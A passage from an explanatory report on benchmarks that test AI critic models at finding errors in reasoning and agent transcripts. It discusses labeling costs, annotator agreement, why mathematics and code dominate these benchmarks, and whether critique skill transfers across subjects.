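Only a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the answer counted as an error. Failed searches, tentative guesses and repaired mistakes didn't count. In the museum example, the agent's reliance on the blog would be an error, but its use of the wrong report would not.

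By this standard, 97.3 percent of the failed transcripts contained an error, but so did 36.9 percent of the successful ones. In one successful transcript, the agent correctly named a history student's essay about the Crimean War without evidence to support its answer. Errors appeared in 2.9 percent of spans where agents were searching and 60.5 percent of spans where they were choosing between candidates.

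These figures may partly reflect the experts' labeling screen, which showed the correct answer and highlighted the proposed errors in red. An expert who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for a mistake and may judge an ordinary guess more harshly. But knowing the answer can also help an expert spot a mistaken step that would otherwise look reasonable.

One case shows how hindsight might affect a label. The agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about the players' scores, the year the loser turned professional and the referee. In the first span, it named the 2021 UK Championship final as a likely candidate. Later it made a clear error, which most critics found, by using the year the winner turned professional to satisfy the clue about the loser. The experts also marked the first span as an error, because the agent had settled on the match before checking all the clues.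 A reader who didn't know the answer might well consider this a tentative guess, which the instructions allowed. Critics didn't see the answer, so those that accepted the guess lost credit for missing the first error.

The red highlighting could also make experts more likely to miss errors that neither model proposed, since they may read unmarked spans less carefully. Unlike DeepFact's experts, they didn't record their own labels before seeing the proposals, so nobody can measure how much the proposals influenced them. Wang and colleagues report neither how often the two experts agreed nor how many errors they added to the models' proposals. Researchers could test for this influence by having some experts label transcripts without proposals or answers, then showing them the proposals and answers and recording every change.

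The final benchmark has 1,000 transcripts, each with at least one error. It can penalize a critic for flagging a correct span, but not for reporting errors in a transcript that has none, even though about 900 of the original transcripts had no labeled errors.

When models read a whole transcript at once, GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 on error spans, 33.9 percent. Wang and colleagues' system, DRIFT, lists the agent's claims, looks for evidence for each and traces where the agent relied on unsupported ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reached an F1 of 54.9 percent, but it identified the first error in only 24.1 percent of all transcripts and 12 percent of the 400 that the team classed as hard. Stronger models have appeared since, so current scores are probably higher. A critic that recognizes a wrong conclusion will still lose credit for the first error if it disagrees with the experts about when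 the agent committed to a guess.

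## Why most critique benchmarks use mathematics and code

Many of the better-known critique benchmarks test critics on mathematics and code, where a checker can identify errors. How common these two subjects are depends on which benchmarks one counts.

### Counting the benchmarks

No survey seems to have counted critique benchmarks by subject. The closest is a list of nine benchmarks in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which is about models that score a solution step by step. The survey describes the list as selective and classifies only two of the nine under mathematics. Others cover questions about images and the actions of web agents, and none covers essays, summaries or philosophical arguments.

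The table below is also a sample. It includes benchmarks that their creators describe as tests of critique, or of detecting errors in models' reasoning or answers. Most of the older ones come from comparisons that Tang et al. and Kamoi et al. published alongside their own benchmarks. The table leaves out tests of more specific tasks, such as fact-checking, finding plot holes and diagnosing agents, and small test sets released with a particular critic model.

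*CriticBench* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) has the same name as a benchmark Luo and colleagues introduced a few months earlier. CriticLeanBench, from *CriticLean* (2025), is about translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) covers tasks with images. ToC-Bench, from *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), asks for limitations that aren't mentioned in a scientific paper. PRMBench and MR-Ben, which *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses together with ProcessBench, test whether a model can find the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. BIG-Bench Mistake does the same for logic tasks such as sorting words.

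| Year | Benchmark | Subject | Source of labels | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CriticBench, Luo and colleagues | Mathematics, code, multiple choice | Answer keys, test suites | Verdict |
| 2024 | CriticBench, Lin and colleagues | Mathematics, code, logic, common sense | Answer keys, GPT-4, manual review | Verdict, correction |
| 2024 | CriticEval, Lan and colleagues | Five open-ended tasks, mathematics, code | People revising GPT-4's drafts | Written critique, score, correction |
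| 2024 | ReaLMistake, Kamoi and colleagues | Writing mathematics problems, two factual tasks | Experts | Verdict |
| 2024 | BIG-Bench Mistake | Logic | Human annotators | Detection of the mistake |
| 2024 | MR-Ben | Science, logic, medicine | Human annotators | First wrong step, explanation, correction |
| 2024 | ProcessBench | Mathematics | Experts | First wrong step |
| 2025 | PRMBench | Mathematics | Adapted from human-labeled solutions | All wrong steps |
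| 2025 | RealCritic, Tang and colleagues | Mathematics, multiple choice | Answer keys | Correction |
| 2025 | *FindTheFlaws* | Medicine, science, mathematics, code, law, Lojban | Experts, test suites | Verdict, explanation |
| 2025 | CriticLeanBench | Formal mathematics | Experts, Lean | Verdict |
| 2025 | *MM-CRITIC* | Tasks with images, including mathematics and code | GPT-4o, using experts' answers | Score, written critique |
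| 2025 | Cooper and colleagues' dataset | Philosophical arguments | Experts' ratings | Ratings of critiques |
| 2026 | MMPCBench, Li and colleagues | Faulty requests with images | Planted defects | Detection, diagnosis |
| 2026 | ToC-Bench | Scientific papers | Reviews, citing papers | Limitations found, precision |
| 2026 | RPCBench, Chen and colleagues | Faulty recommendation requests | Planted defects | Detection, location, response |

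Seven of the 16 benchmarks are mainly about mathematics, code or logic, and another five combine these with other subjects. All seven benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 cover at least one of these subjects, but none of the three from 2026 is mainly about them. Adding the more specific benchmarks for summaries, stories, scientific papers and agents would lower the share that includes mathematics, code or logic from three quarters to about half. But that count would be biased the other way, toward open-ended work, because anyone studying such work will find many benchmarks for it.

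Benchmarks that treat critique as a general skill are still concentrated in mathematics and code, though less than before. The concentration may be stronger in the benchmarks researchers use than in those they publish. *GPRM* (November 2026), a paper on a model that checks reasoning steps, uses ProcessBench and PRMBench to test step-checking and agent transcripts to test whether the model generalizes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses MR-Ben but scores only the location of the first error, not the explanation and correction that the full benchmark also asks for.

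### Labels that cost almost nothing

Luo and colleagues wanted a method that needed as little human annotation as possible. Their CriticBench needed none beyond the answer keys and test suites that already existed. They built it as follows:

1. Google's PaLM 2 models answered each mathematics and multiple-choice question 64 times and each programming problem 100 times. This gave 780,000 valid responses.
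2. A program marked every response by comparing the answer with the key or running the tests.
3. For each question and model, the team kept one right and one wrong response. They chose convincing errors, such as the most common wrong answer or a faulty program that passed most of the tests. This left about 15,000 responses.
4. They kept questions of moderate difficulty, for which a model gave the right answer about as often as its favorite wrong one. This left about 3,000.

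In step 4, the measure of difficulty is

$$\text{correctness rate} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{\text{number of times the most common wrong answer occurs}}$$

If 30 of a model's 64 answers are correct and 28 give the same wrong number, the rate is 1.07 and the question is useful. If 60 are correct and two give the same wrong number, the rate is 30 and the question is too easy.

The team could discard more than 99 percent of its labeled responses. The experts who labeled ReaLMistake took about six minutes per response. At that speed, labeling 780,000 responses would take 78,000 hours.

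The need for automatic marking also influenced what went into the benchmark. One of its three sources was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully. Luo and colleagues used the multiple-choice version because a program could mark it.

However, an answer key makes only the final answer easy to check. Lin and colleagues first matched answers automatically, then had GPT-4 look for correct answers with faulty reasoning, and settled the discrepancies by hand. They also found that some questions about dates had no correct option. Labels for formal mathematics can be very expensive. CriticLeanBench has only 500 items because each one cost tens to hundreds of dollars to annotate.

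A checker can sometimes help label individual steps too. The survey of process reward models describes OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error in a solution by repeatedly dividing the solution. Suppose a solution has eight steps. A model completes it many times from the end of step 4, and some attempts reach the correct answer, so the first four steps are probably sound. From the end of step 6, no attempt succeeds, so the first error is probably in step 5 or 6. This can't work for an essay, because an essay has no correct ending for the attempts to reach.

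Open-ended benchmarks can save money on new expert annotation by reusing existing criticism. ToC-Bench takes its reference limitations for each paper from reviews and from later papers that cite it, and removes any that the original authors acknowledged. The resulting labels omit limitations that these sources didn't mention.

### Agreement about what counts as an error

Reliable labels, as well as low cost, make mathematics and code attractive for critique benchmarks. Kamoi and colleagues paid experts to label ReaLMistake, but still excluded tasks such as ordinary summarization because people couldn't label the errors reliably. They also excluded word sorting and chess because they wanted errors that resembled those in real use. Tasks had to be hard for models but manageable for annotators, so they avoided very long texts and questions that required expert knowledge.

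The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, a model writes a mathematics problem that meets a list of requirements, such as involving fractions or a particular number. In the second, it checks each part of a claim against evidence. In the third, it decides whether a factual question is answerable or contains a mistake.

Fourteen faculty members and graduate students still spent about 90 hours labeling 900 responses, with one person annotating each response and another verifying it. Experts who relabeled a sample of 210 responses had an average F1 of 95.7 percent. The team discarded only 3.8 percent of items because of subjective labels or other errors. This figure is low mainly because the choice of tasks had removed most possible disputes before anyone read a response.

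Kamoi and colleagues hoped that others would test critics on ambiguous errors, and they explained why this is hard. The annotators would have to represent the range of opinion among ordinary people. Each item would need several annotators, which is expensive. Researchers would also need a way to score a critic's yes-or-no verdict when annotators disagree.

*FindTheFlaws* is a compromise between these designs. Its questions have official answers, but experts also marked the errors in long explanations and arguments. It has five datasets:

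- 95 problems from mathematics, science and finance, each with a sound and a flawed solution;
- 191 graduate-level science questions, also with both kinds of solution;
- 319 medical examination questions with answers by GPT-4;
- 648 programming problems;
- 452 model-written arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language.

Because one project covered all these subjects, it gives a rough comparison of how well experts agree in each:

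| Subject | What the experts judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether a program is correct | 96.6% | 0.93 |
| Lojban | Whether each sentence of an argument is flawed | 84.1% | 0.66 |
| Law | Whether each sentence of an argument is flawed | 80.3% | 0.51–0.53 |
| Surgery | Whether each sentence of an argument is flawed | 79.9% | 0.58 |
| Medical examinations | Which of five answers is correct | 60.8% | 0.51 |

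Agreement was much higher for code, but the experts were also doing different tasks. The medical questions were unusually hard because the team deliberately chose mostly ones that GPT-4 got wrong. The percentage for law uses a lenient definition of agreement, which requires only two out of three attorneys to agree on a flaw.

The results for Lojban show that formal rules don't always prevent disputes. A computer program can check whether a Lojban sentence is grammatical, and it had approved the official answers. One of the two reviewers still objected to 18 of the 48 questions, because speakers disagree about whether breaking a certain kind of rule makes a sentence ungrammatical.

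Experts also agreed less about code when they had to criticize written arguments about it. Some arguments reached the right verdict on a program but explained it badly. When a second annotator criticized these arguments, the criticism matched the first annotator's in only 26 percent of cases. Often only one of the two had noticed any flaw. The high agreement on programs therefore comes from asking whether a program works, and it would probably be much lower in a benchmark that asked for written critiques of code.

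Even people who know the right answer may disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. The experts who prepared the flawed science solutions were told to give each one a clear first error. The team then showed a language model both the sound and the flawed solution and asked it to find that error. It agreed with the experts on 73.8 percent of the science questions and 92.6 percent of the 95 other problems. Some mismatches must be the model's mistakes, and no second person took this test. But some probably reflect real ambiguity, since a deceptive solution may contain a misleading but technically true statement before the first false one.

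For the arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, the team excluded from the test any sentence that only one expert had objected to. These made up 16 to 20 percent of the sentences, depending on the subject. Even this intermediate benchmark therefore rarely tests critics on disputed flaws.

### Planted errors that a test can confirm

One of the programs in *FindTheFlaws* is supposed to print the heights of the three tallest mountains in a list of ten, but it skips any height equal to the previous one. If the two tallest mountains are both 3,000 meters high and the third is 2,500, it prints only two numbers. Anyone can confirm the bug by running the program on that list.

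*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) calls this kind of evidence a witness. A witness shows that something has failed, and a judge can check it without understanding the whole solution. The paper proposes a benchmark that has no answer key and accepts an answer if no critic can produce a valid witness against it within a fixed budget. This works only in subjects where errors have witnesses, such as mathematics and programming. A critic who thinks an essay's conclusion is too strong can quote the sentence, but the quotation doesn't prove the critic right.

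Errors are easy to plant in code because a failed test can confirm them. *FindTheFlaws* used GPT-4 to insert subtle bugs into correct programs and kept only the programs that then failed a test. Planting errors in mathematical and scientific solutions took more human work. *FindTheFlaws* started with 187 of these solutions and kept 95 after removing those with unclear explanations, faulty source material or unreasonable errors. Four of the 95 flawed solutions still reached the right answer. In scientific papers and essays, someone also has to judge whether the planted error is actually an error.

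### Corrections that a program can mark

A checker can also grade the correction that follows a critique. RealCritic relies on this, so Tang and colleagues considered only question sets with explicit final answers, which excluded essays and summaries. The 20 suitable sets they found were all mathematical or multiple-choice.

The results are also easier to interpret because readers don't have to trust a judge model. In Lan and colleagues' study, a model correctly revised 13 percent of mathematics and code responses using its own critiques and 44 percent using the reference critiques.

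### Demand from training

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a checker accepts. A reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps were good, so researchers also train process reward models to score each step. These models can choose between solutions, guide a search for better ones or provide rewards during further training. Much of their training data is mathematical, so researchers test them on similar material.

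*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that medicine, finance and science can't rely on fast feedback about outcomes as mathematics can. It also warns that a correct medical answer reached through faulty reasoning can harm a patient. These fields may therefore need good critics more than mathematics does, while providing fewer easily obtained labels for training or testing them.

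This explanation fits the benchmarks that recent papers use, but it is harder to establish than the others. Kamoi et al. and Tang et al. both explain their choice of tasks, and neither gives demand from training as a main reason.

### Whether skill at critique transfers

Researchers have good reason to test new methods on mathematics and code first. When the errors are known, they can tell whether a method helps people find real flaws or merely produces persuasive complaints. A method that fails this test probably isn't ready for philosophical arguments. But a method could pass and still fail elsewhere. Finding a wrong step in a calculation may need little more than repeating the calculation, whereas criticizing an argument involves deciding which objections matter.

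*FindTheFlaws* allows a simple check of whether models that critique code well also critique other material well. The table shows how often five models correctly judged whether the work they were shown was flawed. They judged whole solutions for code and medical examinations, and single sentences for everything else.

| Model | Code | Medical examinations | Surgery | Lojban | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
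| o3-mini | 97% | 84% | 91% | 81% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87% | 83% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 67% | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 62% | 89% | 78% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 45% | 80% | 68% | 73% |

The best critic of code, o3-mini, was also the best on both medical datasets but came last in law. The other four models ranked in the same order in law as in code. Because there were only ten legal questions, o3-mini's true accuracy in law could be from about 58 to 85 percent. The difference between models is clearer in their explanations of flawed legal sentences, which matched the experts' 46 percent of the time for o3-mini and 82 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are old, but the result shows that a high score on code doesn't guarantee a high score in a subject that depends more on interpretation.

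Skill at critique may not transfer even between tasks with objective errors. In ReaLMistake, the January 2024 version of GPT-4 found 60 percent of the errors in mathematics problems written by an earlier version. It found only 12 percent of the errors in the earlier version's fact-checking and 13 percent of the errors in the earlier version's judgments about whether questions were answerable.

Studies show some transfer from critique training on mathematics or code to other tasks. *RefCritic* (2025) trained a critic on mathematics and used it to help another model revise its work. On programming problems, the model scored 51.0 percent without a critic, 52.4 with an untrained critic and 54.1 with the trained one. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 58.7, 57.7 and 59.3. These gains were smaller than those in mathematics. *Critique-Coder* (2025) trained a model partly by having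 it critique code, and its average score on four kinds of logic puzzle rose by 6.1 points, more than with ordinary reinforcement learning on code.

Training a model in one subject can improve or harm its ability to solve problems in another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training raised a model's average puzzle score from 9 percent to between 21 and 24 percent but made it worse at programming. These results measure how well the model solves problems, not how well it critiques answers.

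Tests that cover more subjects can also depend on answer keys. *VersaPRM* (2025) took step-checking models trained on mathematics and tested them in 14 subjects, including law, history and philosophy, to examine their limitations. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) used the same collection of questions, with another language model labeling the steps. All the questions were multiple-choice, so even the philosophy questions had an answer key. Success on them would show that a model can check steps in new subjects, but not that it can judge work that has no answer key.

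The evidence from open-ended work is mixed. A critic that McAleese and colleagues trained to find bugs also found problems in ChatGPT answers that raters had called flawless, and most of those answers weren't code. But extended reasoning didn't consistently change how well models rated philosophical critiques, and Wang and colleagues' training on human reasons helped a model much less with creative writing than with general questions. Neither of these last two studies trained a critic on mathematics or code alone and then tested it on open-ended work. To measure transfer directly, researchers could train one critic on mathematics and another on expert comments about essays, then have new experts judge both critics' complaints about unseen essays without knowing which critic wrote them.
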